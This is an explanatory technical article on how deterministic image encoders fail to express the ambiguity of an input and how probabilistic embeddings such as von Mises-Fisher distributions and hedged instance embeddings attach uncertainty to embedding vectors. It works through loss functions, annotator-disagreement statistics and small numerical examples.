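# Ambiguous inputs and point embeddings: why deterministic encoders cannot state uncertainty, and how it has been attached to embedding vectors

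## Encoders, embeddings and the kinds of uncertainty

An encoder is the part of a neural network that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into a list of numbers called a vector. This vector is the input's embedding. Image search, classification and many other applications use embeddings instead of raw pixels or words because a good encoder gives similar inputs nearby vectors. An embedding is normally a single point and includes no measure of uncertainty. Since 2018, researchers have proposed several methods for adding one.

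*Uncertainties of Latent Representations in Computer Vision* (Kirchhof, 2024) illustrates the problem with two photographs of penguins from the ImageNet image collection. In one, the animal is plainly a penguin. The other contains too little information to be sure, and a viewer could take the animal for a seal or a beaver. A person would think "some aquatic animal", but a standard encoder gives this photograph one exact vector, just as it does the clear one.

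### From image to prediction

Kirchhof writes an image classifier as two functions applied in turn, $f = c \circ e$. The encoder $e$ maps an image $x$ to its embedding $e(x)$, a point in an embedding space that often has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The classifier $c$ takes only $e(x)$ as input and returns a class label such as "penguin". Any component that takes embeddings as input, such as this classifier or a search index that returns the stored images nearest to a query, is called a downstream module.

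Training the encoder usually takes most of the data and computing time, so most computer vision projects start from a pretrained model, whose encoder somebody else has already trained on a large and varied collection of images. That collection is often ImageNet, a name used for two datasets. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, give 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes for ImageNet-1k, and 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories for ImageNet-21k. A project can train a small classifier on the pretrained embeddings, retrain the encoder a little, or search the embeddings as they are.

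### Contrastive training

Some encoders learn from class labels, and others learn by contrastive training, which needs only a way of making pairs. For example, two random crops of the same photograph form a positive pair, and crops of other photographs serve as negatives. Training adjusts the encoder so that the embeddings of a positive pair move closer together and those of the negatives move away from them.

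The usual objective is the InfoNCE loss from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), which Erol, Evren and colleagues (2026), in *When Softmax Fails at the Top*, still describe as the standard one. For an image with embedding $z$, a positive partner $z^+$ and $K$ negatives $z_1^-, \dots, z_K^-$, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(s(z, z^+)/\tau)}{\exp(s(z, z^+)/\tau) + \sum_{i=1}^{K} \exp(s(z, z_i^-)/\tau)}$$

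Here $s$ is the cosine similarity, $s(u,v) = u \cdot v / (\|u\|\,\|v\|)$. It equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity count.

The loss measures how well the model picks out the partner of $z$ from $K+1$ candidates. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the partner, and the loss approaches zero as that probability approaches one. Suppose the partner has similarity 0.9 and each of 255 negatives has similarity 0.1. At $\tau = 0.1$, the partner gets a probability of about 92%. At $\tau = 0.5$, it gets only about 2%, so training would keep pushing the embeddings apart.

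Wang and Isola (2020) proved in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* that as the number of negatives grows without limit, the contrastive loss splits into two terms. The first is smallest under perfect alignment, when both members of every positive pair have the same embedding, and the second when the embeddings spread evenly over the hypersphere. Perfect alignment would give all crops of a photograph the same vector, however much of the animal each crop shows.

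The "available space" is usually a sphere. Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, and most contrastive encoders also divide each embedding by its length, which places it on a sphere of radius one. Cosine similarity is then just the dot product $u \cdot v$. Wang and Isola list several reasons for normalizing embeddings this way. Fixed-length vectors make training more stable. If the embeddings of a class form a tight cluster on the sphere, a plane can separate that cluster from everything else, which makes classification easy. Without the constraint, training could make the probabilities in the loss arbitrarily sharp by lengthening all the vectors, even if their directions did not improve.

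Wang and Isola also cite experimental evidence from Chen and colleagues, whose 2020 work on the contrastive method SimCLR found that scaling the encoder's outputs to length one gave better embeddings.

Scaling embeddings to length one can discard something useful, though, depending on the task. In *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, Feng and Watanabe (2026) tested text search with the query scaled to length one and the documents left at their own lengths. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of searches that require reasoning, one encoder's ranking score was 12.7 with this method and 7.4 with cosine similarity. Cosine similarity did better on tasks that treat both inputs alike, such as matching images with captions in CLIP, a widely used model with one encoder for images and another for captions.

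### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from information missing in the input, as in the second penguin photograph. *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the uncertainty that not even a human expert could reduce to zero. Blur, low resolution and partly hidden objects all cause it. *Probabilistic Contrastive Learning Recovers the Correct Aleatoric Uncertainty of Ambiguous Inputs* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Oh, 2023) points out that photography itself does too, because a flat picture of a solid object never shows the back. More training data would not help in any of these cases, though a second, better photograph might.

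Epistemic uncertainty comes from the limits of the model's training. If a model's training images included no okapis, its uncertainty about a sharp photograph of one is epistemic. A zoologist could identify the animal from the photograph, and adding okapi images to the training set would reduce the model's uncertainty.

An ambiguous input is one with high aleatoric uncertainty, and most work on uncertain embeddings is about this kind.

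### How often annotators disagree

Researchers cannot measure an image's aleatoric uncertainty directly, so as a substitute they show the image to several people and record whether their answers agree. Kirchhof reports that people disagree about the class of 29.9% of the images in ImageNet-1k and 92.2% of those in a dataset with only four classes.

Both figures need careful interpretation. The ImageNet figure goes back to Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), who relabelled the 50,000 validation images in *Are we done with ImageNet?*. They kept the original label wherever a set of models all agreed with it, which left 24,889 images for human raters. Five people judged each labelling task, answering yes, no or maybe for up to eight candidate labels. About 29% of the re-annotated images either contained several objects or belonged to a category with more than one name in ImageNet. For example,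 a photograph of a desk may show a monitor, a keyboard and a desktop computer, which are all ImageNet classes, and "sunglass" and "sunglasses" are separate classes. Raters can therefore accept several labels for an image even when it isn't missing any information.

Another 3,163 images ended up with no label. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) summarises the outcome as about 15% of images with multiple labels and about 6% ambiguous. So probably well under 29.9% of ImageNet photographs are ambiguous in the way the penguin photograph is.

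The labels annotators choose also depend on the question they are asked. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), annotators judged whether a single proposed label was valid for an image. For more than 70% of images, they accepted some other label at least half as often as the official one. When they had to pick the main object from several labels, they selected far fewer labels.

The 92.2% figure refers to data from *Is one annotation enough?* (Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of ten datasets with several annotations per image. It presumably describes the benchmark's only four-class dataset, which consists of 10,237 cropped photographs of pigs' tails from European farms. Annotators with good knowledge of the subject graded the tails by degree of injury. Each image received about seven annotations, and on average 65.3% of them matched the majority. The 92.2%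 and 65.3% figures are consistent if a single dissenting vote makes an image count as disputed. A rate defined that way rises as more annotators label each image, so it is a poor basis for comparing datasets.

Here the ambiguity seems to lie largely in the pictures and the grading scale, since the annotators had only four options and knew the subject. Ordinary photographs are less ambiguous. CIFAR-10H holds 10,000 tiny images in ten everyday classes, with about 51 annotations each, and average agreement with the majority is 95.4%. But an average can hide large differences between images, even within one class. Schmarje and colleagues show images officially labelled "cat" for which the share of annotators who chose "cat" ranges from 4% to 100%.

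### Distributions and measures

A model can express uncertainty about an embedding by outputting a probability distribution over the embedding space instead of a point. Two families of distributions are common.

The first is the Gaussian with diagonal covariance. Each coordinate of the embedding has its own mean and variance, and the coordinates vary independently, so the distribution can be wider along some axes than others but can't be tilted relative to them. This restriction reduces the number of values the model has to output. For an embedding with 2,048 coordinates, it needs 2,048 variances, while an unrestricted Gaussian would need about 2.1 million variances and covariances.

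A Gaussian cloud spills off the sphere on which unit-length embeddings lie. The von Mises-Fisher distribution is the natural replacement, a bell shape on the sphere's surface. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Oh use it in the form

$$P(z|x) = C(\kappa)\exp(\kappa\, \mu \cdot z)$$

where $z$ is a possible position on the sphere for the image $x$, $\mu$ is the mean direction, $\kappa$ is the concentration and $C(\kappa)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Both $\mu$ and $\kappa$ depend on the image. Since $\mu \cdot z$ is the cosine similarity between the two vectors, the density falls as $z$ turns away from $\mu$, and $\kappa$ controls how fast. At $\kappa = 10$ the density at $\mu$ is about 148 times the density 60 degrees away; at $\kappa = 1$ it is only 1.6 times as high. As $\kappa$ approaches zero the distribution covers the sphere evenly, and as it grows without limit the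 distribution shrinks to a point. A high $\kappa$ thus means a certain embedding.

The von Mises-Fisher distribution has a single peak. If an image could show either of two very different things, with nothing in between, the distribution cannot put a peak on each and can only become broad. Kirchhof and colleagues accept this limitation, arguing that a degraded image usually leaves open a range of similar possibilities. That assumption holds well enough when the possibilities are penguins, seals and beavers.

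Many methods reduce the uncertainty to a single number for each input, the uncertainty score $u(x)$, which is higher when the embedding is less reliable. With a von Mises-Fisher distribution, $1/\kappa$ can serve as the score.

Three measures recur in the experiments. Recall@1 measures the embeddings themselves. It is the share of test items whose nearest neighbour in the embedding space has the same class. Researchers often compute it on classes absent from the encoder's training data.

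AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates two groups. It is the probability that a random member of the group that should score higher outscores a random member of the other group, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) mixed equal numbers of ordinary and artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs and tested whether uncertainty scores were higher for the corrupted ones. The weakest of 18 methods reached an AUROC of 0.675, so it ranked about two in three random pairs correctly. A variant called R-AUROC measures how well a score separates embeddings with right nearest neighbours from those with wrong ones.

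Rank correlation is useful when items don't divide cleanly into two groups. It compares two orderings of the same items and runs from −1, for exactly reversed orders, to 1, for identical ones. Mucsányi and colleagues used it to compare uncertainty scores with the entropy of the annotators' labels, which is zero when all annotators agree and rises as their labels become more spread out. On ImageNet, almost all methods scored between 0.37 and 0.46. No method could reach 1 because many images have the same label entropy, and the highest achievable score is unknown.

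The same benchmark used rank correlation to test whether methods can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Twelve of the methods produce a distribution of predictions for each image. A standard formula takes the average uncertainty within the predictions as aleatoric and the disagreement between them as epistemic. If the formula worked, images should often rank differently on the two measures. On ImageNet, their rank correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for no more than 0.45. So although aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are clearly defined, an estimate labelled as one may well measure both.

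## Why a single point cannot say that an input is ambiguous

A point embedding would be enough if every image could come from only one scene. Suppose that a vector $z$ describes everything relevant about a scene, such as which animal is there, its pose and the light, and that a process $g$ turns this description into an image, $x = g(z)$. The vector $z$ is latent, meaning that a model assumes or infers it and nobody can measure it. The encoder has to invert $g$ to recover $z$ from $x$.

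This is possible if $g$ is deterministic and no two latent vectors give the same image. For this case, Zimmermann and colleagues proved in 2021 that, under certain assumptions, an encoder that minimises the InfoNCE loss outputs $Rz$, the true latent vector $z$ after a fixed rotation $R$. The rotation is harmless because it leaves every cosine similarity unchanged. Kirchhof and colleagues build on this proof.

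Real images lose information on the way. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of a silhouette, which infinitely many solid shapes could have produced. Every shape has exactly one silhouette from a given viewpoint, so the process involves no chance, but it still can't be reversed. In other cases chance does play a part, for example when something covers a random patch of the scene. Kirchhof and colleagues describe both cases with a probability $P(x|z)$ of getting image $x$ from latent vector $z$. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the distribution over the latent vectors that could have produced the image:

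$$P(z|x) = \frac{P(x|z)\,P(z)}{P(x)}$$

An encoder in this setting should output the posterior, which shrinks to a point for a clear image and covers several possibilities for an ambiguous one.

### Where the point has to go

*Modeling Uncertainty with Hedged Instance Embedding* (Oh, Murphy and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard example, an image of two handwritten digits side by side. The right digit is clearly a 7, but most of the left one is hidden and it could be a 1 or a 4, so the image could read 17 or 47. A point embedding can lie near the clear images of 17, near the clear images of 47 or somewhere between them.

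The choice depends on the training loss. Under squared error, the best point $c$ minimises the expected squared distance to $z$, which splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\|z - c\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|z - m\|^2 + \|m - c\|^2, \qquad m = \mathbb{E}[z|x]$$

Only the last term depends on $c$, and it is zero when $c = m$. The best point is therefore the average of the candidates, weighted by their probabilities. The remaining error, $\mathbb{E}\|z - m\|^2$, is the total variance of the posterior. This variance measures how ambiguous the image is, but $c$ does not encode it.

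For example, a two-dimensional embedding space might place a clear image of a two-digit number at the coordinates of its digits, with 17 at (1, 7) and 47 at (4, 7). If the visible strokes of an ambiguous image fit both readings equally well but 17s are twice as common as 47s, the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, and the average is (2, 7). A clear 27 has the same embedding. The expected squared error is 2 for the ambiguous image and 0 for the clear 27, but a downstream module that receives only the embedding cannot tell the two images apart.

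Minimising the expected distance instead of its square would place the point at (1, 7), where the clear 17s are. The ambiguous image would then have a plausible embedding, but nothing in that embedding would distinguish it from an image that is certainly a 17.

Contrastive losses can also pull an ambiguous image's embedding to the midpoint between two classes. In the version that Oh and colleagues describe, the loss for a matching pair is the squared distance between its embeddings, and the loss for a non-matching pair is $(M - \text{distance})^2$ if the embeddings are closer than a margin $M$. Suppose images like the ambiguous one are labeled 17 half the time and 47 half the time, and the two clusters lie exactly $M$ apart. If the image's embedding is at distance $a$ from one cluster and $b$ from the other, its expected loss is proportional to $a^2 + (M-a)^2 + b^2 + (M-b)^2$. This is smallest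 when $a = b = M/2$, which is true only at the midpoint. Mucsányi and colleagues explain that the midpoint is a poor answer because the image is plausibly very close to each of the two classes, while the midpoint is close to neither.

Both calculations leave out the other classes. Clear 27s would push the ambiguous image away from their own position, and in a space with more dimensions it might end up in an empty region, which matters for the objections below.

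Text search has the same difficulty. When the documents relevant to a query lie far apart, training moves the single query vector to their geometric centre, according to the 2026 survey *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework*. *Beyond Single Embeddings* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests a model that generates several query vectors in sequence and searches with all of them. It did four times as well as a single-vector model on synthetic data with several separate groups of targets, but the relative gains were 4% and 21% on two real datasets of questions with several answers. The gains were consistently larger where the targets' embeddings were less similar to each other. This fits the formula, since the variance that an average leaves out grows with the distance between the candidates. When the targets are close together, their centre often works well enough as the query vector.

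### The length that scaling removes

Most contrastive encoders scale embeddings to length one, which removes information. If training maximises the expected cosine similarity to $z$, the best unit vector $c$ maximises $c \cdot m$, where $m$ is the average of $z$. The solution is $c = m/\|m\|$, which keeps the direction of $m$ but loses its length.

If two equally likely candidates are at right angles, (1, 0) and (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.707. Scaling it to length one gives (0.707, 0.707), and a clear image of something halfway between the candidates would have the same embedding.

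The discarded length carried the uncertainty. For candidates of length one, the total variance is $1 - \|m\|^2$, so the length of the average determines the spread exactly. With two equally likely candidates at an angle $\theta$, the length is $\cos(\theta/2)$:

| Angle between the candidates | Length of the average | Total variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.866 | 0.25 |
| 90° | 0.707 | 0.5 |
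| 120° | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 180° | 0 | 1 |

Every case except the one in the last row can produce the same unit vector, as long as the candidates lie symmetrically around it. In the last row, the average is the zero vector, which has no direction, so a tiny change in the probabilities determines where the embedding points.

The von Mises-Fisher distribution shows the same relation between length and certainty. In three dimensions, its mean has length $\coth\kappa - 1/\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the concentration. This length is 0.90 at $\kappa = 10$ and 0.31 at $\kappa = 1$, and it determines $\kappa$.

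An encoder's output before scaling need not have length $\|m\|$, because a loss that uses only cosine similarity has the same value at every length and so does not pull the length towards $\|m\|$. Most of the evidence on whether vector length tracks certainty in practice comes from face recognition.

### Latent and observable quantities

A class label can be observed. In the 17/47 case, somebody can uncover the left digit or ask fifty people what they see. If a model gives the label 17 a probability of 70% on each of a thousand images, we can uncover the digits and check whether about 700 are 17s.

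A model can be trained to predict a distribution $Q$ over labels, with a loss of $-\log Q(y)$ when the true label is $y$. The expected loss is smallest when $Q$ equals the true distribution, so with enough labels, minimizing the loss favors accurate probabilities.

Mucsányi and colleagues point out that this guarantee does not automatically carry over to embeddings. The training data contain images and information about which of them belong together, but never the vector $z$. Uncovering the left digit may reveal a 4, but not the coordinates at which this particular handwritten 47 belongs. Contrastive training cannot determine those coordinates, because rotating the whole embedding space leaves the loss unchanged.

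Checking the uncertainty is even harder, because testing whether a posterior is broad enough would require many true latent vectors for the same image, and not even one can be observed. Kirchhof describes this as a problem of "unobservable uncertainties about unobservable latent representations".

Researchers can assess predicted uncertainty in two ways. They can prove that a training method would recover the right posterior under certain assumptions about how images are generated, as Kirchhof and colleagues do for their contrastive loss. They can also test observable consequences, such as whether images with uncertain embeddings cause more retrieval errors or more disagreement among annotators. These tests usually check only the order of the uncertainty scores. Multiplying every score by ten would not change the order or the test result, so a good result does not confirm that the predicted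 spread has the right size.

### What a deterministic network can express

Deterministic classifiers routinely express uncertainty, and the geometric argument does not rule this out. The last layer of a typical classifier computes a score for each class, the dot product of the embedding with a vector for that class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. One exact embedding can therefore produce probabilities of 50% for 17 and 50% for 47.

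This would fail in the two-dimensional digit layout. If the class vectors are evenly spaced like the digits, no embedding can favour 17 and 47 over both 27 and 37. The vectors of 17 and 47 have the same sum as those of 27 and 37, because 1 + 4 = 2 + 3, so the two pairs of scores also have equal sums. If 17 and 47 both score 10, for example, the scores of 27 and 37 must add up to 20, so at least one of them is 10 or more.

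*Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023) describes a similar problem in language models, which Chang and McCallum analysed in 2022. The vectors for "king", "queen", "woman" and "man" roughly form a parallelogram. When only "king" and "woman" are plausible next words, a model that gives both a high score will therefore also give a high score to "queen" or "man".

More dimensions remove the obstacle. In *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) found that, with many classes, an embedding needs $2k$ dimensions for a softmax to single out any set of $k$ equally likely classes. This assumes that the class vectors are well placed and that the encoder can produce any embedding it needs. Four dimensions are then enough for a pair such as 17 and 47.

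A small construction shows how. Treat the right digit as settled and let $t$ be the left digit, from 0 to 9. Give each digit the class vector $(t, t^2, t^3, t^4)$ and the ambiguous image the embedding $(80, -66, 20, -2)$. The score of digit $t$ is then

$$80t - 66t^2 + 20t^3 - 2t^4 = 32 - 2(t-1)^2(t-4)^2$$

The digits 1 and 4 both score 32, 2 and 3 score 24, and all others score 0 or less. After the softmax, 1 and 4 each have a probability of about 49.98%, so a single point represents the ambiguity between them, at least for this classifier.

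Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, which is usually enough to represent ambiguity between a few classes, but learning to represent it is harder. Zucchet and colleagues show that if the encoder only approximates the ideal embedding, their construction needs more dimensions, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of $d/k$, where $d$ is the number of classes and $k$ is the number of possible answers. In a simplified model of training, early progress is also $k$ times slower on a context with $k$ possible answers than on a context with one.

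A softmax is a limited measure of uncertainty about an embedding. It covers only the classes it was built for, while people often use embeddings to search for things that no class list contains. It also ignores how different the classes are. An image that could show either of two similar dog breeds can get probabilities of 50% and 50%, and so can an image that could show a penguin or a beaver, although the posterior over embeddings should be much wider for the second image.

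### Uncertainty in hidden activations

Uncertainty can also be estimated from the inner layers of an ordinary network. In *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020) did this for deterministic classification and regression networks without changing their training. For a given layer, they estimated the distribution of the activation vectors $z$ for each possible output $\hat{y}$ of the network. They then used Bayes' rule to compute two uncertainty estimates for a new input.

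Postels and colleagues measure aleatoric uncertainty by the entropy of $p(\hat{y}|z)$, which is high when several outputs are compatible with the activation vector $z$. They measure epistemic uncertainty by $-\log p(z)$, which is high when $z$ lies in a region where the training data produced few vectors. Deeper layers gave better aleatoric estimates, and their epistemic estimates behaved much like those of deep ensembles, which require training several networks.

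So networks that output only points can give useful uncertainty estimates, but the method also needs a density fitted to the activations of a whole dataset. For example, a point at (2, 7) is suspicious only if we know that clear images rarely land there.

The method also fails if different inputs get the same embedding. Networks trained for a task tend to drop features that the task does not need, so an unfamiliar input can produce the same activations as a familiar one. Postels and colleagues discuss this problem, which is usually called feature collapse. No later processing of the embedding can separate the inputs again, because a function must give equal outputs for equal embeddings. Likewise, if an ambiguous image has exactly the same embedding as the clear 27s, its ambiguity cannot be recovered.

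### Blur as a direction

In a space with hundreds of dimensions, exact collisions should be rare, and an encoder might well reserve some directions for image quality. Oh and colleagues' own experiments give this objection some support. They focused on embeddings with two or three dimensions because, with more, both point and probabilistic embeddings scored in the upper 90s on their digit images. But the digits were an easy dataset, and Oh and colleagues left harder ones to future work.

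Blurring an image moves its embedding. *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (2026) compares clean and blurred ImageNet photographs in an encoder trained to fill in missing parts of images. The average cosine similarity between clean and blurred embeddings falls from 0.97 at the mildest of ten blur levels to 0.79 at the strongest. According to a summary in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Bao and colleagues found that the variance of CLIP's image embeddings shrinks as corruption gets worse, both within classes and between them.

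The most detailed evidence comes from Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*. They left 47 encoders unchanged and trained linear classifiers to predict from an image's embedding how the image had been processed. For models trained on images and captions, such as CLIP, accuracy could exceed 80% for the amount of JPEG compression (six levels), sharpening (three) and resizing (three). Even with 95% of each picture masked, the classifiers identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time for all of these models, against 11% by chance.

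These results show that embeddings contain a good deal of information about image quality, but not that they contain a measure of ambiguity. Many of the changes that Ramos and colleagues tested are invisible to people, and a lightly compressed photograph of a penguin is no more ambiguous than the original. A heavily blurred picture of a zebra may be easier to identify than a sharp picture of a distant bird.

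A more direct test is to train a small network to predict from a frozen embedding how reliable that embedding is. Work on pretrained visual uncertainties has done this with some success. Where it succeeds, the information must have been in the vector, so a point can contain some sign of ambiguity.

### What a point embedding lacks

Information in a vector is of little use if the module that receives the vector does not read it. *Which Way Did It Move?* (2026) found that models that answer questions about videos are bad at telling in which of four directions something moved. But a linear classifier recovers the direction from the frozen vision encoder's output with 99.8% accuracy, and with 96.5% accuracy after the layer that passes this output to the language model. The failure must lie in how the language model uses what it receives.

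A search engine has a similar problem, because it usually compares only distances. In the four-dimensional construction above, the softmax gives 1 and 4 equal probability and 2 and 3 almost none. Suppose the embedding of a clear digit $n$ points in the direction $(2n, -1, 0, 0)$, which gives $n$ the highest score. The cosine similarity of the ambiguous image is then 0.96 with a clear 17, 0.89 with a clear 27, 0.85 with a clear 37 and 0.83 with a clear 47. The search would rank both impossible readings above one of the two possible ones. Different embeddings for the clear images could change this ranking without changing which digit the classifier picks, so correct classification does not guarantee sensible distances.

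Information about image quality can even make search worse, because the distance between two embeddings does not separate differences in quality from differences in content. Ramos and colleagues found that images can count as similar because they share a type of camera or a compression level. In one version of CLIP, 70% of an image's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera (smartphone or other), compared with 54% for DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone.

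Kirchhof's claim that a module working from point embeddings can no longer detect the ambiguity is right for a module that only compares distances. A module trained to find signs of ambiguity may succeed, but it needs suitable training data, and what it learns applies to only one encoder, because another encoder can store the same signs in different directions.

A point embedding therefore lacks a spread with an agreed meaning. The variance of a Gaussian or the concentration of a von Mises-Fisher distribution is defined in terms of distances in the embedding space itself. A search engine could use it to compute the probability that a stored image matches the query, and a classifier could compute how many classes the distribution overlaps. Neither would first have to learn how the particular encoder marks a blurred picture. But a single Gaussian has only one peak, so for the 17/47 image it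 would also cover whatever lies between the two readings.

### Uncertainty about a part that the encoder never received

Some recent work concerns a different kind of uncertainty that is easy to confuse with ambiguity. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a model receives part of an image and predicts the embedding of a masked part. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) gives the example of a street scene with pavement, a parked car and open sky. The masked region could contain a fire hydrant, a pedestrian or a traffic signal.

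A predictor trained with squared error has to give one answer for each input, so the averaging argument applies again. *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) warns that such a predictor can average over the possible targets and output an embedding that doesn't correspond to any typical target.

Giakoumoglou and colleagues' model, S-JEPA, gives the predictor an additional random vector. A small network takes the visible part of the image as input and outputs a Gaussian from which to draw this vector. During training, a second network also receives the embedding of the masked part and outputs a Gaussian that helps to predict that embedding. A penalty on the difference between the two Gaussians trains the first network to account for what could be behind the mask. After training, the model can draw 50 random vectors, make a prediction with each, and use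 the variance of the predictions at each position in the image as the uncertainty there.

The ordinary JEPA always makes the same prediction for a given input, so its variance is zero everywhere. S-JEPA's variance had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the prediction error when all positions from all images were pooled, but an average of only 0.16 within single images. The variance is therefore some guide to how hard a prediction is, but it does not reliably show where in an image the errors are. Giakoumoglou and colleagues acknowledge that a deterministic predictor could estimate a variance in other ways, for instance with an extra output trained to do so.

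The S-JEPA paper calls its uncertainty "predictive rather than perceptual". A probabilistic embedding describes the ambiguity of something the encoder has received, such as a blurred photograph. In S-JEPA, the visible part of the input is clean, and the uncertainty is about something absent.

The distinction depends on what the latent vector $z$ should describe. If $z$ describes the whole street, the mask removes more information from the image, much like whatever hides the left digit of the 17/47 image. If $z$ describes only what is visible, a clean image with a masked region need not be ambiguous. In either case, S-JEPA adds its random vector after the encoder, in the predictor, so the encoder is still deterministic.

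## Hedged instance embeddings: each image as a cloud of possible positions

Researchers embedded words as distributions before they did the same with images. *Word Representations via Gaussian Embedding* (Vilnis and McCallum, 2014) represented each word as a Gaussian instead of a point. Words with broad or multiple meanings, such as "mix" and "graph", got larger variances than specific words such as "electroclash". Oh and colleagues applied the idea to images in 2018 with hedged instance embeddings (HIB). *Probabilistic Embeddings Revisited* (Karpukhin, Dereka and Kolesnikov, 2022) describes HIB as the first use of probabilistic embeddings for image retrieval and for verification, the task of deciding whether two images match.

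The HIB encoder outputs a cloud of possible positions for each image. A clear 17 should get a small cloud, and the 17/47 image should get one that covers both readings. Giakoumoglou and colleagues point out that the cloud describes the image as a whole, so it does not show which part is unclear.

### From distances to match probabilities

HIB learns from pairs of images labelled as matching or not. For two points $z_1$ and $z_2$ in the embedding space, it turns the distance between them into a match probability:

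$$p(\text{match}\,|\,z_1, z_2) = \sigma(-a\,\|z_1 - z_2\| + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

Training adjusts $a$ and $b$ together with the encoder. With $a = b = 2$, the match probability is 0.88 at distance 0, 0.5 at distance 1, 0.12 at distance 2 and 0.02 at distance 3.

For two images, HIB averages this probability over both clouds:

$$p(\text{match}\,|\,x_1, x_2) = \mathbb{E}_{z_1 \sim p(z|x_1),\; z_2 \sim p(z|x_2)}\big[\,p(\text{match}\,|\,z_1, z_2)\,\big]$$

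The average has no simple formula, so HIB estimates it from $K = 8$ random points per cloud. Each point is the cloud's mean plus noise scaled by the cloud's standard deviation, so training can adjust both the mean and the standard deviation.

Oh and colleagues tested two kinds of cloud, a single Gaussian with diagonal covariance and an equal mixture of two such Gaussians. To see the difference, place clear images of 17, 27, 37 and 47 on a line at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, and keep $a = b = 2$. The 17/47 image could then be a point at the midpoint, 1.5, a single Gaussian centred there with a standard deviation of 1.5, or two very tight Gaussians at 0 and 3. Its match probabilities with the clear images are:

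| Clear image | Point | One Gaussian | Two Gaussians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 or 47 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 27 or 37 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.31 |

The point embedding ranks the two impossible readings as the best matches. A single Gaussian narrows the gap but still ranks them above 17 and 47, and only the mixture ranks 17 and 47 first.

### The bottleneck loss

The loss comes from the information bottleneck, a principle for learning an embedding that keeps what helps to predict the target and discards the rest of the input. *Structured Probabilistic Coding* (2023) traces most probabilistic embedding methods back to it. In HIB the target is the correct answer $m$ for a pair, match or no match, and the loss is

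$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(m\,|\,z_1, z_2)\big] + \beta\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z_1|x_1)\,\|\,r\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z_2|x_2)\,\|\,r\big)\Big]$$

The first term rewards correct match predictions. The KL divergence in the second term measures how far each cloud is from a fixed reference distribution $r$, the Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term.

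For a single Gaussian, a coordinate with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ adds $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + v - 1 - \ln v)$ to the KL divergence. This is zero only at $\mu = 0$ and $v = 1$. At zero mean, a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.01 adds 4.1, and the penalty grows without limit as the cloud shrinks to a point. The term also penalizes clouds far from the origin. At unit variance, a mean of 3 adds 4.5.

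Without the KL term, the clouds would have no reason to be wide. If $\ell(z)$ is the expected prediction loss with the image at position $z$, the first term is the average of $\ell$ over the cloud. An average can't be lower than the minimum, so a point at the best position would always do at least as well as a cloud. With the KL term, the best cloud, if it could take any shape, would be

$$p(z|x) \propto r(z)\, e^{-\ell(z)/\beta}$$

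The cloud is therefore wide when many positions give a similar loss and tight when the loss rises steeply. Ideally, a clear image has one position that is much better than the others, while an ambiguous image has several that are about equally good.

The width also depends on $\beta$. If the best position is the origin and the loss rises as $z^2/2$ around it, the best variance is $\beta/(1+\beta)$. That is 0.091 for $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.0099 for $\beta = 0.01$, a ninefold difference for the same image. So even if the clouds rank images correctly by ambiguity, their absolute size depends partly on a setting the researcher chose. Kirchhof and colleagues later found that HIB did not recover known variances.

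Karpukhin and colleagues write the first term with the average inside the logarithm, as $-\log p(\text{match}\,|\,x_1, x_2)$ for a matching pair. Spreading the clouds can then lower the loss for a second reason. In the example above, if the 17/47 image matches each reading half the time, two Gaussians give match probabilities of 0.45, close to the correct 0.5, while the point gives 0.27.

### Comparing an image with itself

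HIB also provides an uncertainty score, the self-mismatch:

$$\eta(x) = 1 - p(\text{match}\,|\,x, x)$$

HIB computes it by drawing two independent sets of points from the same cloud and treating them as if they came from two images. Points from a tight cloud lie close together and probably match, but when the cloud is spread over several readings of the image, many pairs don't match.

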